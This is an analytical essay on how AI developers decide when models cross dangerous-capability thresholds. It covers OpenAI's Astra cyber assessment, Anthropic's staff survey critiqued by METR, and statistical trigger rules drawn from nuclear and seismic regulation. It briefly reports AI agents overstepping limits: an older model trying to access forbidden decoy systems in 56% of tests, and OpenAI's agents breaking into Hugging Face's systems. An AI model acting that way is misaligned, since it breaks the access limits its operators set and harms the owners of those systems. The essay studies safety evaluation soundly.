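A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above "High", by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its tests and pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

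After gathering more evidence, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. By then it had paused some of its training for two weeks to improve monitoring and better isolate its systems, according to National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. When OpenAI tested whether Astra would break into forbidden systems during a difficult task, the model stayed within its assignment. Without its normal safeguards, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to access decoy systems in 56% of comparable tests. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the older model. OpenAI planned to release Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

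Astra is the best example so far in favour of the rule-out standard. OpenAI began restricting work on the model 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion, which confirmed its concern. Had it waited, staff could have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under weaker security. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites a separate incident involving Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into, as a reason for the stricter measures. OpenAI might therefore have tightened security even without any doubt about Astra.

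### Asking the staff

Developers also worry about models that could automate AI research, because progress might then become too fast for people to manage. By early 2026, Claude models scored so highly on most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability that the tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic instead surveyed its own staff about Claude Opus 4.6 and used the results as its main evidence about this ability.

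Anthropic surveyed 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", meaning a probability below 50%. Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and expected Anthropic to correct this.

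Anthropic considered the model below the threshold if no survey participant thought the model had crossed it. But the survey could not distinguish an employee who thought there was a 1% chance that the model had crossed the threshold from one who thought there was a 45% chance. A threshold could therefore count as "ruled out" even if participants thought the model was only slightly more likely than not to be below it. That standard is far more permissive than the one Anthropic applied to the planning trial for Opus 4.

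METR also criticized the survey's wording, which may have encouraged low answers. The title and introduction told staff that the survey would help to rule a threshold in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". It objected that Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk. METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but people may still find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than in a form. METR doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work in the first place.

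Nevertheless, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had to make the decision before release, so it could not have had the evidence from public use.

Anthropic had also surveyed seven researchers about Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher's work, and all seven said no. Its September 2026 public summary of the tests on Claude Opus 5.5 cites other evidence and doesn't mention a survey, though the company may still use one internally.

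### Anthropic's weapons thresholds since February 2026

In 2025, Anthropic applied a fixed set of protections when it was in doubt about a threshold. It rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports, which argue for an overall level of risk from its models, so doubt can have a different result. According to METR, Anthropic's February report says that the Risk Reports will need to become more comprehensive if the company becomes less confident that Opus 4.6 cannot automate research. This fuller argument is a much less definite consequence than switching on a safeguard.

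For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still links thresholds to safeguards. CB-1 covers helping people with basic training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping develop new ones, which takes rare expertise. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but concludes it has not reached CB-2.

Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as reaching the CB-1 threshold because it was about as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" the same way. It therefore used filters that block dangerous requests in real time. Anthropic had already judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be below the higher CB-2 threshold, and Opus 5.5 performed about as well. Experts who tried to use Opus 5.5 for weapons work found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts. It also made scientific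 errors that users without expertise in the field didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts. The company still restricted access to some biology research abilities that could be used for harm, even though the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

A precaution can last indefinitely once Anthropic compares each model with its predecessors. Anthropic called the protections for Opus 4 provisional in May 2025. In September 2026, its summary for Mythos 5.1 said it was still hard to say with full confidence whether any model had reached the threshold for known weapons. In October it applied the same protections to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model that it had checked against this threshold using only automated tests. This may well be the right decision, but Anthropic made it without having to settle whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

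The CB-2 threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the threshold used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now focuses on whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold seems easier to rule out, because a model could help a competent team considerably without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. The weaknesses Anthropic cites for Opus 5.5 are mostly reasons why it could not replace such a specialist.

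### What happens when tests saturate?

The main objection to the rule-out standard is that it depends on tests a dangerous model would pass and a safe model would fail. Several of these tests can no longer rule out danger because models score too high on them. On one set of virology questions with images, human experts averaged 22.1%, and even Sonnet 3.7 scored higher. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, gives a score of 57.4% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. A high score doesn't prove that a model can help build a weapon, but it means the developer can no longer cite a low score as evidence that it can't.

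The developer can then treat every capable model as having crossed the threshold, as Anthropic has done for CB-1. This follows the rule and requires little judgement. Its main drawback is that safeguards will sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic expected its original filters for Opus 4 to affect only a narrow range of requests, so it could justify acting on a small probability of danger. The argument is weaker for safeguards that limit biology research more broadly, because many scientists would lose access to useful tools if a developer applied those safeguards to every model it had any doubt about.

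The developer can instead look for other evidence that the model is below the threshold, as Anthropic has done for CB-2 and AI research. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case on CB-2 depended on people's observations of the model's weaknesses in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and technical guidance. Such observations can be more informative than a test score, but they are slow to collect and depend on who is observing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who closely follows AI companies' system cards, argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3, but that its process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

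Anthropic's best reply is that it can build harder tests. Its staff made one from engineering problems they had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, well below the 85% that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would reach. The company also reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and that METR's tests supported its conclusion. The test score is better evidence than the survey on Opus 4.6, because outsiders can compare it with a published limit. However, the 85% is a judgement about what such a model could do, and newer models may saturate this test as well.

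So the rule-out standard still requires judgement, and developers do not claim otherwise in their replies. Developers could make that judgement easier to check by asking for probabilities. METR recommended that Anthropic's survey let staff give any percentage, or at least include an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%. Anthropic could ask the experts who test its models for weapons risks the same kind of question. It would also have to state the highest probability it would accept. With a limit of 5%, for example, Anthropic could not have used its survey on Opus 4.6 to rule out the threshold.

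## The case for using the full spread of expert judgement

A developer that has collected probabilities from its experts can reduce them to one best estimate and add a margin, or it can combine the experts' full distributions into one and apply the trigger to that. With the second method, the experts' doubts and disagreements affect the decision directly, so nobody has to guess how large a margin would cover them.

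### Three trigger rules

The expected-harm rule compares the harm that safeguards would prevent with their cost:

trigger if p × H × r > C

Here p is the yearly probability of the disaster without safeguards, H is the harm it would do, r is the share of the risk that the safeguards would remove, and C is their yearly cost, including the value of any legitimate use they block. Suppose the disaster would do 10 billion dollars of harm, and the safeguards would remove half the risk for 50 million dollars a year. The safeguards are then worth having if p is above 1%.

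If p is uncertain, the developer uses its mean. If p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%, the expected harm is the same as if p were exactly 2%. The rule's main drawback is that harm and cost must be in the same unit, so the developer has to put a monetary value on deaths.

The exceedance rule avoids this:

trigger if P(R > T) > q

Under an exceedance rule, the developer triggers safeguards when the probability that the true yearly risk (R) is above the risk threshold (T) exceeds the highest probability it will accept (q). The rule-out standard becomes an exceedance rule once the developer states q. If q is 5%, the developer triggers safeguards when the 95th percentile of R is above T. However, the rule ignores how far above the threshold the risk might be. If T is 1%, a risk of 2% and a risk of 50% count the same.

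The tail-average rule looks only at the worst part of the distribution:

trigger if the mean of R over its worst 5% > L

The developer chooses the limit L and could use the worst 1% or 10% instead. This measure comes from finance, where it is called expected shortfall. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies it to losses from AI and gives the formula:

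ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × the integral of VaR(u) from u = α to u = 1

VaR(u), or value at risk, is the percentile u of the losses, so the formula averages every percentile above the chosen level α. Value at risk is popular in finance, but Perrier notes that critics fault it for ignoring the shape of the distribution beyond the chosen level. This matters for rare disasters. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, the 95th percentile of yearly losses is zero, because 98 years in 100 pass without one, but the average over the worst 5% of years is 40% of the disaster's full loss.

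### Applying the rules to the panel

The simplest way to combine the five experts' judgements is to give each a weight of one fifth, as if all five experts were equally likely to be right. Other methods would give different figures.

Each expert's 95th percentile is five times their best estimate. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm of the risk is:

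σ = ln(5) / 1.645 ≈ 0.98

The mean of a lognormal distribution is then:

mean = best estimate × e^(σ²/2) ≈ best estimate × 1.61

The mean is higher than the best estimate because the distribution is lopsided. A true risk five times D's best estimate of 0.8% would be 3.2 percentage points above it, but a true risk one-fifth of that estimate would be only 0.64 points below it.

| Expert | Best estimate | Mean risk | Probability that the risk exceeds 1% |
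|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.16% | about 1% |
| B | 0.2% | 0.32% | 5% |
| C | 0.3% | 0.48% | about 11% |
| D | 0.8% | 1.3% | about 41% |
| E | 5% | 8.1% | 95% |
| Average | 1.28% | about 2.1% | about 31% |

The panel's mean risk is about 2.1%, twice the threshold. In the example with 10 billion dollars of harm, the safeguards would prevent about 103 million dollars of expected harm a year, roughly twice what they cost. If the median best estimate of 0.3% were used instead, they would seem to prevent only 15 million dollars of harm a year and would stay off.

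The probability that the risk exceeds 1% is about 31%. If the developer counted only best estimates, it would be 20%, since only one of the five experts gives a best estimate above the threshold. The difference comes almost entirely from the other four, who each acknowledge that their estimates might be too low. Expert D alone adds about 8 percentage points.

The worst 5% of the combined distribution starts at a risk of about 10% and averages about 20%. Almost all of this tail comes from expert E. The worst 5% of expert A's distribution averages about 0.8%. A developer that used the tail average would therefore need to set L well above 1%, or it would restrict models that nearly everyone considers safe.

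The mean and the exceedance probability can also lead to different decisions. Suppose one expert in twenty is sure that the risk is 30% and the rest are sure it is negligible. The mean is 1.5%, which is above the threshold, but the exceedance probability is only 5%. If all five experts on the panel had given a best estimate of 0.5%, the mean would be about 0.8%, but the exceedance probability would be about 24%. The expected-harm rule gives more weight to a small chance of a very high risk, while the exceedance rule gives more weight to a larger chance of slightly exceeding the threshold.

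### What a median leaves out

The best argument for using the whole distribution is that most of the expected harm can come from a possibility that most experts think unlikely. Suppose the disaster would kill 10,000 people. At the panel's mean risk, about 207 deaths are expected each year, and 78% of them come from expert E's distribution. At the median risk of 0.3%, only 30 are expected. A developer that uses the median therefore leaves out about six sevenths of the expected deaths without having decided that E is wrong.

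This argument only requires the developer to think that E has some reasonable chance of being right. People reason this way about ordinary dangers. If four mechanics said that a car's brakes were fine and an equally good fifth mechanic said that they might well fail, few drivers would go with the median opinion and set off down a mountain.

The same reasoning applies to a single expert's doubts. D's best estimate, 0.8%, is below 1%, but D's mean, 1.3%, is above it. If D were less sure, with a 95th percentile ten times the best estimate instead of five, the mean would rise to 2.1% even with the same best estimate. The expected-harm rule therefore calls for more caution when an expert is less certain, without anyone having to add a safety margin.

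### Reactors

American nuclear regulation has used mean risk estimates for decades. When an operator wants to change a reactor's licensing terms, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks at how much the change would raise the yearly frequency of core damage, meaning serious damage to the fuel. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, it does not normally consider a change that adds more than one in 100,000. It considers additions between one in a million and one in 100,000 only if the plant's total is below one in 10,000. It will consider smaller additions even if the total has not been calculated. The limits for a large early release of radiation are ten times stricter.

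The operator's analysts assign a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as the failure rate of a pump, and use these to calculate a distribution for the frequency of core damage. The NRC compares the mean of that distribution with its guidelines. NRC staff had already called for using the mean in a 1997 paper.

Analysts also need the whole distribution to get the mean right. Suppose an accident requires two pumps of the same type to fail, and the analysts think the failure probability for that type is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Both pumps share whichever figure is true, so the probability that both fail is either 1% or 25%, which averages 13%. Multiplying the mean failure probability of 30% by itself would give only 9%. The NRC tells analysts to account for this correlation unless they can show it is unimportant.

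The problem also arises with AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. An expert who has underestimated the model's ability at one step of an attack has probably underestimated it at the others. Most current risk models treat the steps as independent, so they probably underestimate the mean risk.

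The NRC considers means adequate for uncertainty about inputs, but not for the possibility that analysts used the wrong model or left something out. Operators must therefore also show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result. They must keep sufficient safety margins and several layers of protection too, so the precedent doesn't show that an AI developer using means could safely drop its margins.

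### Earthquakes

Earthquake hazard is more like AI risk because experts have limited evidence and interpret it differently. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each used experts to estimate the hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. According to the National Academies, the two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but their mean estimates for particular sites differed greatly, with Livermore's consistently higher. A regulator could therefore have reached different conclusions about the same plant depending on which study it read.

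The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC, spent four years working out how to use experts in seismic hazard studies and published its procedure in 1997. The NRC's current guidelines describe the aim as representing the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the span between the distribution's upper and lower limits.

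In the more demanding versions of the procedure, a team of experts first collects all the relevant data and models. Supporters of rival models then defend them against challenges at a workshop. The team builds its own distribution by weighting the models it finds defensible, and presents a preliminary version for criticism at another workshop. A separate panel of reviewers follows the project throughout and must confirm in writing that the team considered the relevant views and justified its choices. The results show how often shaking of a given strength is expected at the site. The NRC notes that analysts can present them as a mean or as percentiles.

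The experts are expected to learn from each other and change their minds, so this procedure does much more than average five numbers from a questionnaire. The team leader also questions the limits of each expert's range, because people tend to make their ranges too narrow. On the AI panel, A and E would have to explain to each other why their estimates differ by a factor of 50, and they might discover that they had been thinking of different kinds of attack.

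The NRC acknowledges in its guidelines that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right distribution. Confidence has to come from how the experts carried out the work and from the reviewers' approval. Regulators still accept such studies for decisions about nuclear plants, so proof that a distribution is correct can't be a precondition for using one. However, seismologists at least have a catalogue of past earthquakes to work from.

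### Proposals for AI

Google DeepMind already refers to expected harm in one of its thresholds, which covers models that help with cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues quote this phrase in their comparison of developers' policies and, following a recommendation by Koessler and colleagues, would base thresholds for all misuse on expected harm. They would use it only to inform where capability thresholds should go, not to decide whether a developer should release a model. They want to replace their illustrative inputs with estimates from structured expert elicitation, along with incident data and tests. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any figure.

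Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and others that produces a full distribution. Experts estimate the probability of success at each step of an attack, and analysts fit a distribution to their answers. A computer then repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and calculates the damage. This gives a range for the expected yearly damage, which a regulator could compare with a threshold. Jackson and colleagues also discuss a method based on Bayesian networks. It is designed to estimate the probability of crossing a risk threshold, so it is closer to the exceedance rule.

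Experts at the workshop the paper draws on worried that many current methods underestimate total risk because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. Setting thresholds may therefore require upper-bound estimates. This is a reason to use a tail average, or a low limit on the probability of exceedance, rather than the mean of an incomplete model. The NRC similarly lists stricter guidelines as one response to gaps in an analysis.

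Touzet and colleagues go furthest towards a regulatory system. In one arrangement they propose, developers would have to model their risks, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with predefined risk tolerances before certifying a model for deployment. They want developers to report uncertainty explicitly and pay particular attention to unlikely but severe outcomes. They leave policymakers to decide how much risk to tolerate.

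Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) tries to connect the probability of crossing a threshold with the probability of very large losses. It describes an AI system with one randomly varying parameter, which might stand for the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system. Below a critical value, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a different state and the loss can be large. Perrier's theorem concerns the probability that the loss, Y, is greater than some large amount, y:

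P(Y > y) = P(parameter ≥ critical value + η(y))

Here η(y) is a distance beyond the critical value, and it shrinks to zero as y grows. If this holds, the probability of an extreme loss is almost the same as the probability of crossing the threshold at all, so limiting the probability of a crossing also limits the probability of an extreme loss. That would be a good argument for the exceedance rule, since its main weakness is that it ignores how bad a crossing might be.

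The model does establish that a loss of any size is no more probable than a crossing, since no loss occurs without one. But the two probabilities become nearly equal only if even a slight crossing leads to practically unlimited losses. In Perrier's main example, the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value, so larger losses require the parameter to go further past it. The probability of crossing therefore overstates the probability of the largest losses. A limit on crossings would still protect against extreme losses, but it might be stricter than necessary.

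Perrier presents the paper as short and exploratory. It uses no expert judgements and sets no trigger. Its randomness comes from changes in the system, whereas the panel's uncertainty comes from what the experts don't know. The paper lends some support to the exceedance rule, but a developer could not use it to choose a limit.

### Can one extreme expert force the trigger?

Critics object that using the full spread gives too much power to whoever provides the highest number. The US Department of Energy (1992) faced this problem with a standard on earthquake hazards that drew on the Livermore results. A revised draft included the contribution of "expert #5", which the previous draft had left out. One reviewer objected that this raised the estimate of ground shaking by about 25–40%, and said numerous studies justified excluding the expert.

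The objection is strongest against the expected-harm rule. On a panel of five with equal weights and intervals as wide as these, a single expert with a best estimate above about 3.1% can push the mean risk over 1%, even if the others are certain there is no risk. An expert who wanted the safeguards on could exaggerate. This is harder on a larger panel, and with twenty experts the best estimate would have to be above 12%.

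One expert has less influence under the exceedance rule, because each of the five can contribute at most 20 percentage points to the panel's exceedance probability. Replacing E with someone who saw no risk would lower that probability from 31% to about 12%. The panel would still trigger the safeguards if the limit were 10%, but if the limit were 25%, it would trigger them only with E included.

It can be right for one expert to tip the decision. If E has a one in five chance of being right, the expected harm is as high as the mean, and the developer should act on it. The developer can check how much its decision depends on that assumption by varying E's weight. If the other experts share the remaining weight equally, the mean stays above 1% unless E's weight falls below about 6%. Anyone who wants to leave the safeguards off despite the mean would therefore have to argue that E is much less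 credible than the others, and E's high answer alone doesn't show that.

The NRC's guidelines for seismic studies would require the team to remove E's view if it had no credible basis, rather than keep it at a low weight for the sake of including everyone. A low weight can have unforeseen effects on the results, and it lets the team avoid judging whether the view is credible. The team must record its reasons for any exclusion, and the reviewers check them. AI developers would need the same checks, and an independent panel should decide on exclusions, because a company in a hurry to release a model has a motive to dismiss its most worried expert's view as indefensible.

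### Choosing the limit

The other common objection is that a limit of 5% or 10% is as arbitrary as a safety factor of 3 or 5. The limit is a choice, but its meaning is clearer. A 5% limit always means that the developer accepts up to a 5% chance that the risk is above the threshold, whereas the chance allowed by a factor of 3 depends on how uncertain the expert is. If an expert's best estimate is a third of the threshold, the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 13% when the expert's interval is as wide as those on the panel, but less than 1% when the upper end of the interval is only twice the best estimate.

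The choice of limit also matters less in this example than the choice of factor did. The panel's 31% exceedance probability triggers the safeguards at a limit of 5%, 10% or 25%, whereas factors of 3 and 5 led to opposite decisions. Other panels will have probabilities closer to the limit, so the choice of limit will matter more for them.

As with the rule-out standard, developers can derive the limit from how bad a missed danger would be compared with a needless restriction. Critics could dispute that comparison and propose a better one. They would find it much harder to argue usefully about whether a factor should be 3 or 5 when nobody has said what the factor is supposed to cover.

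A regulator can use limits without treating them as exact. The NRC describes the boundaries in its guidelines as indicative and intentionally blurry. Its staff examine an application more closely as the figures approach a boundary, and an operator whose figures are slightly too high may argue that the analysis was conservative. An AI regulator could likewise require more testing and outside review when the exceedance probability is close to the limit.

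However, the NRC allows this flexibility only when its own staff make the decision. Operators that approve their own changes cannot count the guidelines as met if their figures exceed them, though they can submit the case to the NRC for review. AI developers mostly approve their own releases, so the nuclear precedent supports a firm limit for them, with flexibility only where an independent body reviews the case.

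## The case against relying on expert probabilities

A limit on the exceedance probability is only as reliable as the experts' probabilities. Sceptics think these are mostly guesses, and that combining guesses carefully doesn't make them reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) set out this view in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write about human extinction, but much of their reasoning could also apply to mass-casualty attacks.

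### From missing data to guesswork

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so some forecasters use substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

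A good theory can make up for missing data. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no theory predicts either nearly as well as scientists can predict asteroid impacts.

Experts are left to rely on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The participants' written reasons contained a lot of speculation and no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster.

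A forecaster with a good record might deserve trust without giving reasons, but a record is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

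The argument is weaker for some decisions that developers face. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasts may help companies with their own decisions. They object to governments using forecasts, because a government owes a justification to the people whose freedom it restricts. A developer may add filters to its own model on a hunch, but a regulator needs reasons it can explain to those it bans from publishing model weights.

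### False precision

The panel's exceedance probability of 31% depends on the experts' best estimates and intervals, the assumption of a lognormal distribution and the decision to weight everyone equally, although it looks like a measurement. If each expert's interval ran from a tenth of their best estimate to ten times it, the probability would be about 34%, and the mean risk would rise from about 2.1% to more than 3%.

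A developer with a 10% limit would trigger the safeguards either way, so this much imprecision does no harm. Sceptics worry that the experts could be wrong by far more than their intervals allow. The calculation gives 31% regardless of how long the experts have studied the question.

Lohn makes the related objection that a probability distribution imposes structure the evidence rarely justifies, such as a particular shape or the requirement that the probabilities of the outcomes people have thought of add up to one. Lohn would have experts also report how much they don't know.

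### A die with unseen faces

Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6, if none of the hidden faces has a star, or as high as 4/6, if all of them do. You might still put the probability at 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have stars.

The roll is a matter of chance, but your uncertainty about the hidden faces is ignorance that you could remove by turning the die over. If you found one more star, the lower and upper bounds would both become 2/6. You would still give a probability of 1/3, as you did before you looked, even though you would know much more about the die.

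Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper figure Plausibility, using terms from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. An expert divides a total of 1 between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). Then:

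Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6.

An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% might have no ignorance, with C at 0.25 and N at 0.75, so Plausibility is also 25%. Or the expert might have almost no evidence either way, with C at 0.001 and N at 0.003. The probability is still 25%, but Plausibility is 99.7%.

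Experts can also disagree less than their probabilities suggest. In a study of AI extinction risk, one group gave a probability of 0.1% and another gave 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had a Belief of 0.05% and differed only in how much evidence they saw against catastrophe. On the panel, A may similarly have reasons to think the model is safe, while E may know of none.

Imprecise probabilities also replace a single probability with a range. In the die example, Belief and Plausibility are the ends of such a range. Lohn warns that this isn't always the case, especially after an analyst has combined the views of experts who contradict each other. If the developer treated every panel member's view as acceptable, the probability that the risk is above 1% could be anywhere from 1% to 95%. That range accurately summarizes the disagreement but gives the developer little help with its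 decision.

### A trigger based on the upper bound

Suppose a developer triggers safeguards whenever the Plausibility that a model's risk is above the threshold exceeds a limit, L. Since Plausibility is 1 − N, the rule is:

trigger if N < 1 − L

With a limit of 10%, the safeguards stay off only if the evidence of safety has a weight of at least 0.9. This is a strict form of the rule-out standard, because a lack of evidence never counts in the model's favour. A player who applied the same limit to rolling a star would have to see that all six faces of the die were blank, because even one hidden face would leave a Plausibility of 1/6, or about 17%.

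The trigger fires whenever ignorance is greater than the limit, regardless of the other evidence. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and have no evidence against it. Their combined Plausibility is 100%, so a trigger with any limit below 100% would fire.

The rule also triggers safeguards if the developer distrusts its experts. Lohn describes an analyst who considers each expert only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance. Even if an expert is certain that the model is safe, the Plausibility that it is unsafe is still 70%. Bringing that figure below 1% would take thirteen such experts, all certain and with independent evidence. Experts who have read the same papers would not count as independent. Under this rule, doubting the experts leads to more restrictions, which is probably not what most sceptics want. Lohn recognizes that high ignorance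 may produce alarmingly large figures and lead to more aggressive policy.

A trigger based on the lower bound would almost never fire for a new kind of catastrophe, because there would be little direct evidence that one was coming.

The result can also depend on how the analyst combines the experts' estimates. Suppose the same two experts assign their remaining 85% and 80% to the outcome that no catastrophe will happen. One standard rule gives a combined Plausibility of about 4%. Another counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives 32%. A developer with a 10% limit would leave the safeguards off under the first rule and switch them on under the second.

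Lohn considers these varied results an important shortcoming. Experts might also be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability, since they have had less practice. The brief's main recommendation is therefore the modest one that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. A wide gap between the bounds suggests that more research could change a developer's mind, so the bounds would help it decide what to do next, but they are less suitable as a trigger for safeguards.

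### Risk thresholds that inform but do not decide

Koessler and colleagues share the sceptics' doubts about risk estimates but would still use them, mainly to help set capability thresholds. Companies could also consult risk thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, but neither decision should depend on them alone.

Supporters see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company that considers harm directly is less likely to restrict a harmless ability. It can also compare deaths from cyberattacks with deaths from biological attacks, and avoid putting most of its effort into the smaller danger. A limit set in advance makes an estimate harder to ignore. Regulators could also set the amount of risk they allow and let companies find cheaper or better safeguards.

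Koessler and colleagues' main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to draw on, and the relevant information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold intelligence about possible attackers. General-purpose models also have too many uses for anyone to foresee them all. To make it harder for companies to skew their estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor for each stage of an attack, such as acquiring or releasing a biological weapon. People also disagree about how to value lives and how cautious to be, but they respond that companies already make these choices implicitly when they develop and release models.

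Under this approach, a company whose risk estimate was too high might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. The company could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too lenient if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate. This flexibility makes sense while estimates are poor, but it creates a loophole, because a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate it dislikes. Someone outside the company should judge whether the reason is good enough.

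Koessler and colleagues would rely more on risk thresholds if the estimates improved. Researchers have since built more detailed risk models, but even the cyberattack calculation by Anterola and colleagues relied on illustrative inputs. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that established risk analysis methods were still used comparatively little for frontier AI. The methods have improved more than the data, so the 2024 position of Koessler and colleagues still seems right. Cyberattacks may become the first exception, because they happen often enough for analysts to check their estimates.

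### What experts think about thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts from government, business, academia and civil society to take part in autumn 2024, and 166 did. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases the statements most relevant to uncertainty.

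| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainty, for example through safety margins | 1.38 |
| The lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a system | 1.22 |
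| The limitations of model tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Developers should use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Risk estimates are too unreliable for risk thresholds to be part of a strict rule | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The rating of 1.38 shows broad support for allowing for uncertainty. It doesn't show that respondents preferred margins to full distributions, because the statement mentioned margins only as an example and no other statement mentioned distributions.

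Respondents were almost as concerned about model tests as about risk estimates. This counts against the reasoning of Koessler and colleagues, who prefer capability thresholds because they consider tests much more reliable. Respondents also gave more support to using risk thresholds directly in release decisions than to using them to set capability thresholds, the reverse of the paper's priorities.

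The average of zero on strict rules probably reflects opposing views that largely cancelled out. Schuett and colleagues describe it as the absence of a strong opinion, but their figures imply that at most about 22% of respondents chose the neutral answer. Respondents in the private sector were roughly neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others mildly favoured it (0.70). The widest disagreement in the survey was over whether to have compute thresholds at all.

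These results are a rough guide to opinion. Only 116 people finished the survey, about a fifth of them from the private sector, and none of its statements covered whether thresholds were a good idea at all. In a separate public consultation, one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

### The judgement inside a capability threshold

Capability thresholds, which sceptics might prefer because nobody has to estimate a probability, still contain an unstated judgement about probability. In the earlier hypothetical example, two groups a year attempt an attack, and the capability threshold is the level at which each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. A developer that releases a model just below that level without safeguards accepts a yearly risk of almost 1%, even if nobody at the company has calculated it.

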